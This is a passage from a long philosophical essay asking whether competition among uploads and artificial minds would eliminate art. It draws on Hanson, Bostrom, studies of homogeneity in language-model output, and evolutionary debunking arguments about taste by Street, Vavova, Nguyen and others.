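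The fate of group music is harder to predict. Copies of one mind might trust each other from the start because they share memories and aims. They would still have to deal with other lineages, and if singing together builds trust quickly, it might take less effort than negotiating a contract. But Mehr and colleagues' point about free riders would apply more strongly, because a mind that could switch off its own response to the music could gain the others' goodwill and give nothing back.

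### What the conclusion depends on

For competition to remove both art and the taste for it, all of the following must be true:

1. Minds differ in how much they spend on art, and their copies or successors inherit the difference.
2. No government, agreement or strong defence protects art-makers from their competitors.
3. Resources are scarce, and minds can still gain them at each other's expense.
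4. Art costs its makers more than it brings them in pay, rest, skill, reputation and allies.
5. Minds can lose the taste for art without losing abilities they need.
6. The competition lasts long enough for the disadvantage to add up.

Uploads would almost certainly meet the condition about inheritance. Assadi splits the absence of protection into three questions, about world government, coordination and defence, and multiplies the probabilities to get the lowest reasonable estimate of the chance that competition decides the future. Applying the same method to all six conditions shows how demanding they are. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all six together would have a chance of about 26%. These figures are only illustrative, but someone can find every condition plausible and still think the conclusion more likely false than true.

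A weaker conclusion, that minds would stop making art but keep the taste for it, doesn't depend on the fifth condition.

The hardest of these conditions to judge is whether art uses more resources than it brings in. The answer could differ between a hummed tune and an opera, and between a mind that works alone and one that has to win over strangers. Selection would act on each case separately, so the most likely early result is a narrower range of art, with the kinds that are useful and take few resources outlasting the rest.

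## What could keep art going among competing minds?

Hanson thinks farmers, who mostly lived near subsistence, spent less time on music and art than the foragers before them. They still spent some, so competition reduced art without ending it. Art could also shrink but survive among uploads and artificial minds. It might be useful to them, or they might inherit a liking for it that selection is slow to remove. It might also take so few resources that selection hardly acts on it, or some authority might protect it.

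### A liking for patterns

Any capable mind has to find regularities in what it observes. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began building a theory of beauty on this fact. In his theory, an observer compresses the experience it stores, much as a computer shrinks a file by describing a repeated pattern only once. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to the observer is the one it can describe most briefly, given what it already knows. A thing is interesting only while the observer is still finding shorter ways to describe it, and the observer's reward is the number of bits this saves.

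Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to store a new melody, then notices that the second half repeats the first half a few notes higher. She now needs only 600 bits, and the 400 bits she saves are her reward. White noise gives her no reward because it contains no pattern to learn, and a single held note gives her almost none because she grasps it at once. Schmidhuber proposed giving artificial agents the same kind of reward so that they would look for experiences they could learn from.

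If the theory is right, it may be hard to remove the pleasure in music without damaging curiosity, which is useful to any mind with much left to learn. Kanad Chakrabarti's *After Interregnum, Indra's Net* (2023), an essay on whether superintelligent machines might make art, notes that creativity also helps a search jump away from a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best available.

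But Chakrabarti also distinguishes this kind of creativity from art, and the same distinction weakens the defence based on curiosity. A mind that enjoys finding patterns can find them in protein structures or market prices as well as in fugues, and competition would favour minds that looked where the patterns were profitable. Curiosity may also become less useful. Hanson expects useful discoveries to become extremely rare in the very distant future, when small disadvantages would have had the longest to add up. Since the reward ends when the learning does, the theory also doesn't easily explain why people play a favourite song for the hundredth time.

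### What uploads might use art for

Bostrom's auditors could check an upload's skills and savings more easily than whether she would stay loyal to her team when a rival offered her more. Hanson expects ems to let teammates read the surface of their minds while hiding their feelings from outsiders, so they would often still have to prove their loyalty. He also predicts that ems will reverse the recent trend away from religion and ritual, perhaps through more group singing. Employers would usually copy whole teams together, and each new team would soon develop its own culture.

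Ems would have another test of loyalty, though. Hanson expects them to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially well. A team song would be weak evidence of loyalty compared with these tests, although it might still be a pleasant way to build trust.

In Hanson's forecast, stories serve as marketing. Many characters come from well-known clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. The plots are still about conflict and broken norms in ancestral settings, with less death and fast action than our stories have. Ems also show off through clever speech more than fast speech, because anyone can buy speed. A clan might pay one young member to do something impressive that many older copies could later brag about. If that were a concert, a single performance would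 advertise thousands of workers at very little cost to each.

Copying could similarly reduce the working time lost to leisure. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* describes an em who takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for the day and then deletes them. Suppose the holiday is a three-hour concert and each copy works for ten hours. The concert takes up about 0.03% of their combined time, yet every copy remembers it. Such a society could keep its taste for music, though its members would spend very little time listening.

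The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that most ems would have such tastes. He argues on Econlib that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life. If so, it is a mistake to predict ems' behaviour from that of typical people. Hanson also expects workaholics, so the two disagree about how far the selection would go. In the comments, a reader asked what ems would produce and suggested music, novels and video games as one possibility. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

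Hanson expects ems to keep their major capacities because engineers could only tweak their brains. Alexander raises a more serious problem, since he thinks a few tweaks would be enough to end their leisure. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and an em has no body to suffer side effects. If a dose went wrong, her employer could reload her from a backup. Researchers could run trials on thousands of identical copies. An employer who also controlled the reward centres of his workers' brains could make them want nothing except to finish the current task.

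Ems like these might keep the capacity for art and never use it. But Alexander's argument is strongest for jobs in which a wandering mind is only a nuisance, such as drafting routine contracts. Designers and negotiators may need stray thoughts, and employers who removed those thoughts would get worse work. An interest in art would probably last longest in those occupations.

### Tastes learned from human culture

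Artificial minds could begin with something like human tastes without being copies of human brains. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, including poems, stories and many opinions about both. It is unclear whether this gives it our range of tastes.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what language models write when a request has no single right answer. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They then used software to score how similar the responses were, with 1 for the closest match. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated requests averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the model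 Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a tone and a rough length, so their similarity score is about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

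Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Time was a river in 80.5% of the responses. The earlier study had described a second cluster in which time was a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 13.6% of the new responses and 3.3% of the original ones that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined. The rest of the new responses used a variety of less common images. Time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried.

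People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same requests, which Jiang and colleagues didn't do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale with paid volunteers online, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Some of the narrowness in models' writing is only a default that prompting can change. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among responses with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, so the prompts may have changed the wording more than the ideas.

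Jiang and colleagues also compared models' ratings with people's, which is closer to a test of taste. They collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, in which people either scored a response or chose between two. Models' ratings matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed strongly or considered the responses about equally good. Some of this drop is to be expected, because any judge's scores will correlate less with people's when the items are similar in quality. But developers train other models using "reward models" that score responses. Jiang and colleagues warn that if a reward model prefers one of two responses that people like equally, training will favour that one over the other.

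Developers of artificial minds could narrow art without meaning to if they optimise for average ratings. A taste that a tenth of people share strongly may hardly affect the average, so developers would gradually train that taste away.

None of these experiments shows that a model enjoys anything. A model's choice between two poems shows only a preference in its behaviour. A wine merchant with no sense of smell could learn which bottles customers love and stock only those. So an artificial mind might pass on our preferences for a long time without feeling the pleasure they express in us. Even if it did enjoy art, its descendants might not, because selection can change inherited tastes like any other trait.

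### Reasons that only a superintelligence would have

Chakrabarti considers minds that might make art for reasons unlike ours. Like uploads, they would probably have no courtship or childhood for art to serve. A single superintelligence might have nobody to communicate with. Several superintelligences could predict one another accurately, or show one another their code to avoid conflict. Art would be a poor substitute for this because it is ambiguous, though Chakrabarti thinks the ambiguity is part of why people enjoy it.

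Competing minds might find other motives for making art. A superintelligence might simulate the humans who led to it, much as people honour ancestors or visit museums. It might expect to meet aliens eventually and prepare works that could improve their lives. It might have some equivalent of pleasure and create things just for that. Chakrabarti also points out that evolution often finds new uses for old tools, and that art has already served religion, community-building and the storage of wealth. Once a civilisation has solved most of the problems it cares about, it might naturally fill its time by continually creating things.

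Chakrabarti stresses how uncertain these possibilities are. Most of them also require spare resources. A mind competing for computing power can't devote a planet to a monument unless the monument helps it win. A superintelligence without rivals could spare the planet, but it might have no audience. Competition would no longer threaten art, so its survival would depend on whether that mind wanted any.

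### Making art slowly, or later

Art could also survive among minds that need very few resources, such as retired ems running slowly. In an example from *Book Review*, an em who costs $100 a year at full speed costs 10 cents a year at a thousandth of that speed. Ten dollars invested at 1% would pay for this indefinitely, and she would experience about a week every twenty years. A retired string quartet could go on playing for as long as faster minds left its hardware and savings alone. That might not be long for the quartet, since a war a thousand years from now would interrupt it after about a year of playing.

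Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that minds that want to fill the universe with happy lives need not lose a race to settle it. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians would fall behind if they stopped at every star to do so, but they could expand at almost full speed and spend their resources on what they value only after reaching the most distant galaxies available. Minds that value art could likewise put off making it until they had finished expanding.

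The delay would barely slow their expansion. A probe already has to carry the software and records needed to navigate and build more probes. Instructions about what to do after the expansion might add a billionth to this information, and Shulman suggested that they might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. And digital minds could compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their aims need not drift on the way.

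Hanson replied that a patient civilisation could keep a large share of the resources, but that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader thought such patience would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human. But somebody has to launch the probes and pay for instructions that may not benefit anyone for billions of years.

Hostile neighbours may also force the owners of a settled star system to keep spending on defence forever. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, and that owners who felt threatened could use up their resources quickly instead of saving them.

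His argument is a good answer to the claim that a race through space must eliminate every other aim. It is much less helpful in a city of uploads, where rivals are close by and it may never be safe to stop competing. Even where the plan works, it protects art by postponing it, perhaps for billions of years.

### Paying art-makers to stay level

Another approach is to change what competition rewards. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom proposed that policy could favour eudaemonic agents, for instance by subsidising them and taxing their rivals, and the tax could be surprisingly small.

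Suppose art-makers hold a share x of all resources and everyone else holds 1 − x. In each round, other lineages multiply their resources by G, while art-makers multiply theirs by only G(1 − c), where c is the fraction of growth that art costs them. Now let a levy take a fraction t of what the others have after growing, and pay it to the art-makers. For each unit they began with, the others end up with G(1 − t), and the art-makers end up with G(1 − c) + Gt(1 − x)/x. Their shares stay level if these amounts are equal:

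1 − t = 1 − c + t(1 − x)/x

This simplifies to t = cx. The levy is small when there are few art-makers to support. If art slows growth by 1% and art-makers hold a tenth of all resources, everyone else pays 0.1%.

But a lineage that escapes the levy grows faster than those that pay it. The table shows how many rounds such a lineage would need to grow from 1% of all resources to half. The last row uses roughly the cost of display from the earlier comparison between displaying and hiring an auditor.

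| Growth that art costs | Art-makers' share of resources | Levy on the others | Rounds until an untaxed lineage holds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | About 4,600 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | About 920 |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | About 28 |

A mild levy might therefore survive some evasion for a long time, but a heavy one would need almost complete enforcement. This is why Bostrom thought steering evolution would require a singleton. Under a weaker arrangement, lineages outside it would eventually outgrow those inside.

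Voluntary payments probably couldn't replace the levy, even if most minds wanted art to survive. Each would benefit from its survival whether or not she paid, so each would be tempted to let others pay. Future minds who would have loved art can't pay for it now. And a lineage that gives up art to grow faster pressures its rivals to do the same, but has no reason to consider their loss.

The authority would also have to decide what qualifies as art. Suppose a lineage collects the subsidy by printing the same cheap picture a million times. It has an art-maker's income without the expense, so it grows faster than everyone else by exactly the fraction c that real art-makers give up. Hanson has made a similar point about limits on reproduction, which can favour those who are best at avoiding them. A badly designed subsidy could favour minds that are very good at satisfying inspectors but have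 no interest in art.

### Who would choose?

An authority that could inspect every mind and tax every lineage could protect art, but it could also ban whatever its rulers disliked, and no outside competitor would be left to replace it. People who fear tyranny more than the loss of art may reasonably prefer to risk competition.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he considers what could prevent one. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Separate powers could agree to do the same, if they could trust one another to keep the agreement. If defence were much easier than attack, neither would be necessary, because each community could ignore its competitors and spend what it liked on art.

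Assadi thinks new technology could make such choices easier. Reliable lie detection might help rivals keep agreements. Artificial minds that make the main decisions and enforce the law could preserve a complicated set of values far better than books can, because such minds needn't age, can correct copying errors, and can return to an earlier state if their goals drift. He also gives some evidence that choice can prevail over competition for a while. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though he thinks they could gain economically by relaxing the restrictions.

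But the chance to choose may come too late. If competition has already changed what people value, those who finally take control may not want to bring art back. Assadi considers it plausible that such an erosion of values would be an existential risk, meaning it would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. He also warns that trying to stop it may be hopeless or create other serious risks. So even someone sure that losing art would be terrible can't conclude that we should build a singleton to prevent it.

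Another question is what entitles us to decide for our descendants. Hanson asks readers who dislike the world of ems to look at it first from the point of view of its inhabitants, most of whom would be glad to be alive. Alexander agrees with Hanson that our ancestors would have been just as horrified by our era. He grants that his values may be provincial and arbitrary but wants to defend them anyway.

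A policy could require that new minds keep the capacity to enjoy art without imposing our own favourite works or styles, and leave them free to decide what to do with that capacity. This would still restrict our descendants and burden them somewhat, but they could at least learn what art offers before giving it up, and they could return to it later.

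## Does knowing where our taste came from give us a reason to give it up?

A sceptic could call Alexander's defence of his own values mere stubbornness. The sceptic would argue that if we love music because it once helped our ancestors win mates or calm babies, our love has nothing to do with the worth of music, and we needn't mind if our descendants lose it.

But a belief isn't wrong just because it has a history. A child who believes that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher drilled it into her is still right. The sceptic has to show that the history of our taste makes error likely.

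### The argument in steps

The philosopher Katia Vavova (2021), in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, sets out a debunking argument against moral beliefs. Applied to beauty, it has these steps:

1. Evolution influenced our judgments about what is beautiful.
2. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it leads to true judgments.
3. What is beautiful is not the same as what it paid our ancestors to find beautiful.
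4. If a judgment reflects the influence of a process that favours neither the truth nor anything that goes along with it, the judgment is likely to be mistaken.
5. So our judgments about beauty are likely to be mistaken.

The third step is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. Selection favoured true beliefs about tigers only because they helped people survive. Even so, the beliefs it favoured were mostly true, because people who misjudged tigers were killed. The sceptic needs beliefs about beauty to be different, so that selection would have favoured them whether or not they were true.

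The first step has better support for morality than for beauty. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks why people hold the values they do when so many others are possible. Almost everywhere, people think they should look after their children and return favours. Hardly anyone thinks they should harm someone for being kind to them, and creatures who thought so would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks people inherit only simple tendencies to feel drawn to some things, and that culture and reflection then shape their judgments.

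Nobody has an equally convincing list for beauty. Newborns respond to rhythm and melody, and people may share a liking for landscapes with water and a long view. But a taste for bare concrete or atonal music probably never affected how many grandchildren anyone had. An evolutionary argument can discredit less of our taste if we learn much of it from one another.

### Street's dilemma

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or worth doing regardless of the attitudes we have or would have after reflection. Aesthetic realism is the same view about beauty. Street asks realists how the evolution of our values relates to the facts about value, and she argues that neither of the two possible answers works.

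Suppose an aesthetic realist says that natural selection shaped our taste without any relation to what is actually beautiful. Then only an extraordinary coincidence could have brought our taste close to the truth about beauty.

The realist might answer instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive beauty. This is a scientific claim, so it has to compete with other explanations. According to the savanna hypothesis, we like half-open country because our ancestors did well there. Adding that the country was also beautiful and that our ancestors perceived its beauty explains nothing more.

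Some philosophers connect our sense of beauty with the worth of beautiful things. Stephen Davies, quoted on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, suggests that the universal need for food, water and shelter may give people a basic taste in landscape. That taste would then be a fair guide to where one could live. A realist about beauty would still have to explain why being good to live in makes a place beautiful, and why people also admire glaciers and deserts.

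Street's own solution is to give up realism. If beauty depends on what we would admire after reflection, it is no coincidence that our taste roughly matches what is beautiful. We could still misjudge a particular painting, because we might change our minds about it if we thought harder. But evolution couldn't have led our taste as a whole away from beauty, because there would be no beauty independent of our taste.

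The philosopher Guy Kahane similarly argued in 2011 that evolutionary debunking arguments presuppose objective value, since evolution can lead us away from the truth about value only if that truth doesn't depend on our attitudes. He also argued that it is hard to limit such arguments to only some of our values. Someone who dismisses the love of music as a leftover from courtship usually keeps other values that evolution explains at least as well, such as concern about pain or the wish to have descendants.

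Vavova disagrees with Kahane about what the argument presupposes. She thinks it needs only the third step, which many people who reject realism would accept. Someone might hold that beauty is whatever attentive, well-informed people would enjoy, and still suspect that our evolved reactions are a poor guide to it. But this person can test that suspicion by learning more and looking again. A realist would also need to know whether what such people enjoy is really beautiful.

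Few people hold the view that Street's dilemma threatens. In *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, the philosopher Louise Hanson (2018) finds that aesthetic realism in this strong sense has hardly any supporters. Many self-described aesthetic realists mean only that judgments of beauty can be true, and they explain this truth by how suitable observers would respond. Daan Evers defends the strong view in *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, but he cites studies in which the vast majority of lay people denied that judgments of beauty are objective.

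But what people say about beauty in general may not match how they argue about particular works. Evers quotes the philosopher Malcolm Budd, who thinks it would be absurd to doubt that Bach's *Art of Fugue* is better than a few tones Budd has just thrown together. Many people who call beauty subjective would probably agree.

Louise Hanson's main concern is that many philosophers accept moral realism but refuse to take aesthetic realism seriously. She examines five supposed differences between morality and beauty and argues that none justifies treating them so differently. For example, beauty often depends on colours and sounds, which may exist only for creatures with senses like ours. But the wrongness of a cruel remark depends on hurt feelings, and moral realists don't conclude that its wrongness is a matter of opinion. Another supposed difference is that we can judge something beautiful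 only by enjoying it. Yet "It's beautiful but I don't like it" doesn't sound contradictory the way "It's true but I don't believe it" does.

If Louise Hanson is right, a sceptic who uses evolution to dismiss beauty would have to find a relevant difference between beauty and morality before insisting that it would be objectively wrong for our descendants to suffer.

### What each theory would undermine

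Theories about how art evolved have different consequences for our judgments. If taste evolved to assess signals that are hard to fake, it responds to something real, such as the maker's skill and patience or the owner's wealth. We may then be right to admire a carved screen as a difficult piece of work. But it is doubtful whether being hard to make also makes it beautiful. Fabian Dorsch (2011), in *The Aesthetic Relevance of Empirical Findings*, points out that a painting could reveal its painter as an ideal parent without having much aesthetic value, since many other activities also show skill. So we have some reason to distrust our judgment that a thing is beautiful if we would abandon it on learning that the thing had been easy to make.

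Runaway selection is much worse for a realist about beauty, because a different taste could have spread just as well. Nothing would have corrected a population that started out admiring ugly things. But the same history reassures someone who thinks that beauty consists in pleasing a certain audience. The ornament evolved by pleasing that audience, so on this view a peahen that prefers long tails isn't making a mistake.

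Our judgments about art may be reliable even if our enjoyment of it is an evolutionary by-product. Our ability to prove theorems about very large prime numbers is presumably a by-product too, and it gives correct results. Learning that a pleasure is a by-product can still correct a false belief that goes with it. Someone who thought Pinker's cheesecake must be nourishing because it is sweet should drop that belief, but it would be odd for them to conclude that the cheesecake doesn't taste good.

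None of these theories settles why people value art today. A man may start going to the opera to be near someone he loves, and keep going after the romance ends because he has come to love opera. Dorsch argues that our reasons for valuing art may have changed similarly since art began. People now seek it out because they are curious about other lives, want distraction or hope for intellectual company. They also admire artists who died centuries ago and can't be potential mates. An inherited motive might still influence us without our noticing, but Dorsch thinks that showing this would take much more evidence about what motivates people.

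Dorsch also separates explaining why people play football from judging whether they play it well. Similarly, an evolutionary explanation of why string quartets exist doesn't show whether a particular quartet is any good.

### Can we have evidence that all our taste is wrong?

Vavova's main reply to the debunking argument concerns what we may assume while we assess it. If we may assume a few things about beauty, for instance that Bach's fugues are more beautiful than Budd's scrambled notes, we can check what evolution inclined us to like against those assumptions and correct our taste where the two differ.

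Suppose instead that we may assume nothing about beauty. Then we can't show that what our ancestors benefited from liking differs from what is beautiful, because we have nothing to compare their tastes with. Either way, we have no reason to give up our judgments as a whole.

Assuming that some of our judgments are true can look like cheating. In Vavova's example, an optometrist tells a patient that his colour vision may be faulty, and the patient replies that a chair is blue and looks blue to him, so he can't be colour-blind. But the optometrist can rely on other people's eyes and on instruments, whereas nobody has such an independent test if everyone's taste is challenged at once. Vavova's reply removes a reason for thinking that our taste is mistaken, but it doesn't show that our taste is accurate.

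C. Thi Nguyen, in *Debunking Taste*, credits Vavova with the most powerful version of another reply. Evolution also shaped our ability to reason, because reasoning helped our ancestors survive. If such an origin were enough to discredit a judgment, it would also discredit the reasoning in the debunking argument. A sceptic can answer that our ancestors' reasoning about tigers and rivers was tested against the world in a way their taste never was. This is plausible for everyday reasoning, but less so for the abstract philosophy the sceptic also needs.

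Louise Hanson raises a different objection in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2017). Her example is a classroom in which every child can read at third-grade level. One explanation is that the school admits only children who already can. This explains why the room contains these children instead of others, but not how one of them, Katie, learned to read.

Natural selection works like the admission rule. It explains why the world contains creatures with certain tendencies, but not how any one of them came to hold a particular belief. To discredit someone's belief, we usually need to know how that person acquired it. If you discovered that somebody had slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, you should doubt that he did, because the pill caused your belief. Louise Hanson argues that evolutionary debunkers haven't shown anything comparable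 about our moral beliefs, and that their arguments in other areas have the same fault.

Applied to art, the objection is that the evolution of hearing doesn't explain how a particular listener came to think a sonata beautiful. She may have heard it fifty times and learned to follow every voice. But her history also includes the hearing she inherited, and a sceptic can ask whether anything in that history would have made her judgment accurate. Louise Hanson accepts that realists may have trouble explaining how we know objective facts about value, but regards that problem as separate from evolution.

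### Loving a work and dismissing one

Everyday attacks on taste do concern individuals. Someone may tell you that you like opera only because you want to seem classy, or superhero films only because big studios trained you to. Nguyen asks what we should do when we believe such an explanation but sincerely love the work.

Nguyen imagines an argument between an Art Populist and an Art Expert. The Populist accuses the Expert of using difficult art to keep others out. This accusation comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that the right tastes show that a person comes from the right class. When people from other classes learn those tastes, the elite can adopt new ones. Nguyen's immigrant parents had him study classical music so that he could move up in society, but at college he found that the elite now preferred free jazz and obscure house music. The Expert replies that popular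 taste is simple because companies profit from simple, predictable entertainment.

These stories are compatible, so a person could accept both and conclude that nobody's taste is any guide to beauty. Nguyen doubts that anyone could live by that conclusion, because we still have to decide what to read, cook and hang on the wall. Our feelings about art also tend to stay the same after we accept that they have a bad origin, which Nguyen calls "phenomenal resistance". A friend of his, an activist who understood structural racism well, was sure that she loved gentle coffeehouse songs and couldn't enjoy rap because racist parents had raised her in an all-white community, but rap still sounded ugly and hostile to her.

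People can overrule their moral feelings more easily than their tastes. A man who grew up believing that women should obey men can decide that this is prejudice and treat women as equals, even while the old feeling lasts. It makes much less sense to spend years listening to music one can't enjoy because one has decided it is better. People resist overruling their tastes most in personal choices. A teacher who loves only European novels can put others on her syllabus, but at home she will probably go on reading what she loves.

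Some debunking changes what people love. Nguyen used to find diamonds beautiful. Then he learned that an advertising campaign had taught people to associate them with lasting love and social status, and he decided not to waste money on a diamond engagement ring. This discovery was easy to act on because it concerned one narrow taste. Another time, someone pointed out that an action film he loved relied on crude fantasies of power, and the film began to look tawdry to him. He had learned something about the film as well as about himself.

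Nguyen's main proposal is to use debunking arguments against the limits of our taste. Suppose a woman loves opera and despises rap out of snobbery. If we tell her that her contempt is therefore poor evidence about rap, she only has to listen again, whereas concluding that opera isn't beautiful would require her to disbelieve what she hears. The proposal also reconciles the Populist and the Expert, because each has reason to try what the other loves.

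Nguyen followed this advice himself. As a student, he realised that nearly all his books and records were by white authors and musicians, and that this was because of his schooling and his parents' education. He still loved Beethoven and Dostoevsky just as much, but he also tried to appreciate music he had dismissed, and rap became one of the great pleasures of his life.

He gives two reasons for treating loves and dismissals differently. One is that people are more willing to seek a new pleasure than to give up an old one. This explains how they behave, but doesn't show that their loves are more accurate than their dismissals. The other is that people usually have better evidence for their loves. Subtle art takes time to appreciate, and people who think a genre worthless won't give it that time, so they never discover that they were wrong. Those who love a difficult work have usually paid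 it much more attention.

The same reasoning applies to our descendants' art. Bostrom feared that whatever displays survive competition might be worthless. If we could see no beauty in them, that would be weak evidence that they had none, because our senses evolved under different conditions and we would have spent no time learning to appreciate them. But these limits don't show that the displays are beautiful, or give us a reason to think less of the music we already love.

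### How well we know our own pleasures

Nguyen's argument relies on our noticing what is good in the works we love. In *The Perniciousness of Higher-Order Evidence on Aesthetic Appreciation*, Sackris and Larsen (2023) argue that we often can't tell what causes our pleasure. They reject the common philosophical view that when people perceive a work properly, their enjoyment is a reliable sign that it is good.

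In one experiment, experienced wine drinkers tasted white wine dyed red and described it in terms usually used for red wine. Experts on painting have made similar mistakes. When people thought Vermeer had painted *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, they considered it one of his finest works. It was a forgery by Han van Meegeren, and an art historian writing fifty years later found it astonishing that anyone could have taken it for a Vermeer.

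Other listeners also influence what we like. Matthew Salganik and colleagues let more than 14,000 people hear, rate and download songs online. Some participants could not see what others chose. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs reached the top in different groups. The songs that did best among participants who could not see others' choices never did very badly in the eight groups, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

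Sackris and Larsen call such findings "higher-order evidence", or evidence about how well we can judge other evidence. They compare it to a detective discovering that he has made mistakes with fingerprints before. In their main example, a student called Susan sees Monet's water lilies in a museum and loves them. She then learns that people tend to like an image more after seeing it repeatedly, and she has probably seen reproductions of the water lilies hundreds of times. She can't tell how much of her pleasure comes from the paintings themselves.

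This is a problem for Nguyen, because a person can't attend to a work for long without becoming familiar with it. After many hours of listening, a Beethoven lover may have discovered how good the music is, or she may simply have got used to it, and she could feel equally certain in either case.

Dorsch had already answered some of this evidence. The experimenter had misled the wine drinkers about the wine, so their mistake doesn't show that people misjudge red wine when they know it is red. The experiments on repeated viewing used good Impressionist paintings, and it can take time to see what is good about a painting. Dorsch wondered whether really bad paintings would benefit in the same way. When Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, people liked the paintings less after seeing them more often. So familiarity may sometimes help people recognise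 faults.

Sackris and Larsen reply to optimists like Dorsch that nobody can undo a lifetime of exposure or know when every irrelevant influence is gone. Hiding the artist's name would remove one influence, since knowing that a painting is an early Picasso may make us overrate it. But many philosophers think we need that knowledge to appreciate the painting properly.

Even so, Sackris and Larsen accept some judgments of quality. They are fairly certain that trained artists paint better than they do, and they would rather not try prison wine. They mainly doubt comparisons between good works, such as the claim that Vermeer was so much better than van Meegeren. If they are right, we may be wrong about which works are among the greatest, but that is a much smaller mistake than thinking art is worth keeping when it isn't.

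### Believing in beauty and wishing for it

If Susan judged the water lilies a masterpiece because they gave her pleasure, she now has some reason to doubt that judgment. But Sackris and Larsen see no reason for her to doubt that she enjoyed them, since she has only learned something about what caused her enjoyment.

Susan may also wish that there will be paintings, and minds that enjoy them, long after her death. This wish is different from a report of her own pleasure or a judgment about Monet. If there are no such paintings or minds, her wish will be unfulfilled, but it won't be false, as a belief that they will exist would be. The debunking argument concludes that our judgments are likely to be mistaken, and a wish can't be mistaken in this way.

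Parents' love for their children is as clear a product of natural selection as any human feeling. A mother who learns how it evolved learns why she cares about her child, but gains no reason to care less. She wants her child to be happy, not to spread her genes. Similarly, people can want music to continue without wanting anyone to win mates with it. A sceptic who asks why we should grieve over the end of a mating contest confuses the cause of our wish for music with its object.

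We can still criticise wishes on other grounds. Many depend on beliefs. For example, a woman who wants temple music to continue only because a god enjoys it has reason to reconsider if she stops believing in the god. Someone else may wish for things that are beautiful whatever anyone feels about them. Nothing could fulfil that wish if aesthetic realism were false, so Street's dilemma should worry this person. And some people might lose their wish for art once they understood where the wish came from, even if its history revealed no mistake.

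People can also easily confuse wanting art with believing that losing it would be bad. If there are facts about which futures are better, the belief can be false, so a sceptic can use the debunking argument against it. Someone who gave up the belief could still want art and act on that wish.

But if people who want art aren't making a mistake, neither are minds that don't want it. Descendants who had lost their taste for music might know everything we know and reason perfectly well, and still have no reason to bring it back.

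## What exactly would be lost in a world without art?

A world without music could be worse even if the minds in it had lost their taste for music and didn't miss it. Similarly, someone who has never had a close friend may not miss friendship but could still be worse off without it. How much would be lost depends on what makes art and beauty valuable, which philosophers disagree about.

To compare their views, imagine an "artless world" of conscious, contented uploads. They enjoy their work, care about one another and make steady progress in medicine and engineering, but none of them makes art or finds anything beautiful. Their planet still has mountains and sunsets, and an archive preserves our paintings, books and recordings. One of them could work out the structure of a sonata from the archive, but would feel nothing on hearing it.

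### Beauty that nobody sees

If beauty has worth even when nobody notices it, a world without art would keep some of what we value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought beauty had no such worth. He argued that nobody would think it rational to produce natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. When people call beauty objective, he thought, they usually mean that one standard holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from every mind. He granted that an artist may work without thinking of an audience, but he thought it reasonable to pursue beauty only so far as it makes human lives happier or more excellent.

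G. E. Moore quoted this passage in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903) and rejected it. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. He stipulated that nobody had ever seen or could ever see either world, but still thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He added that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

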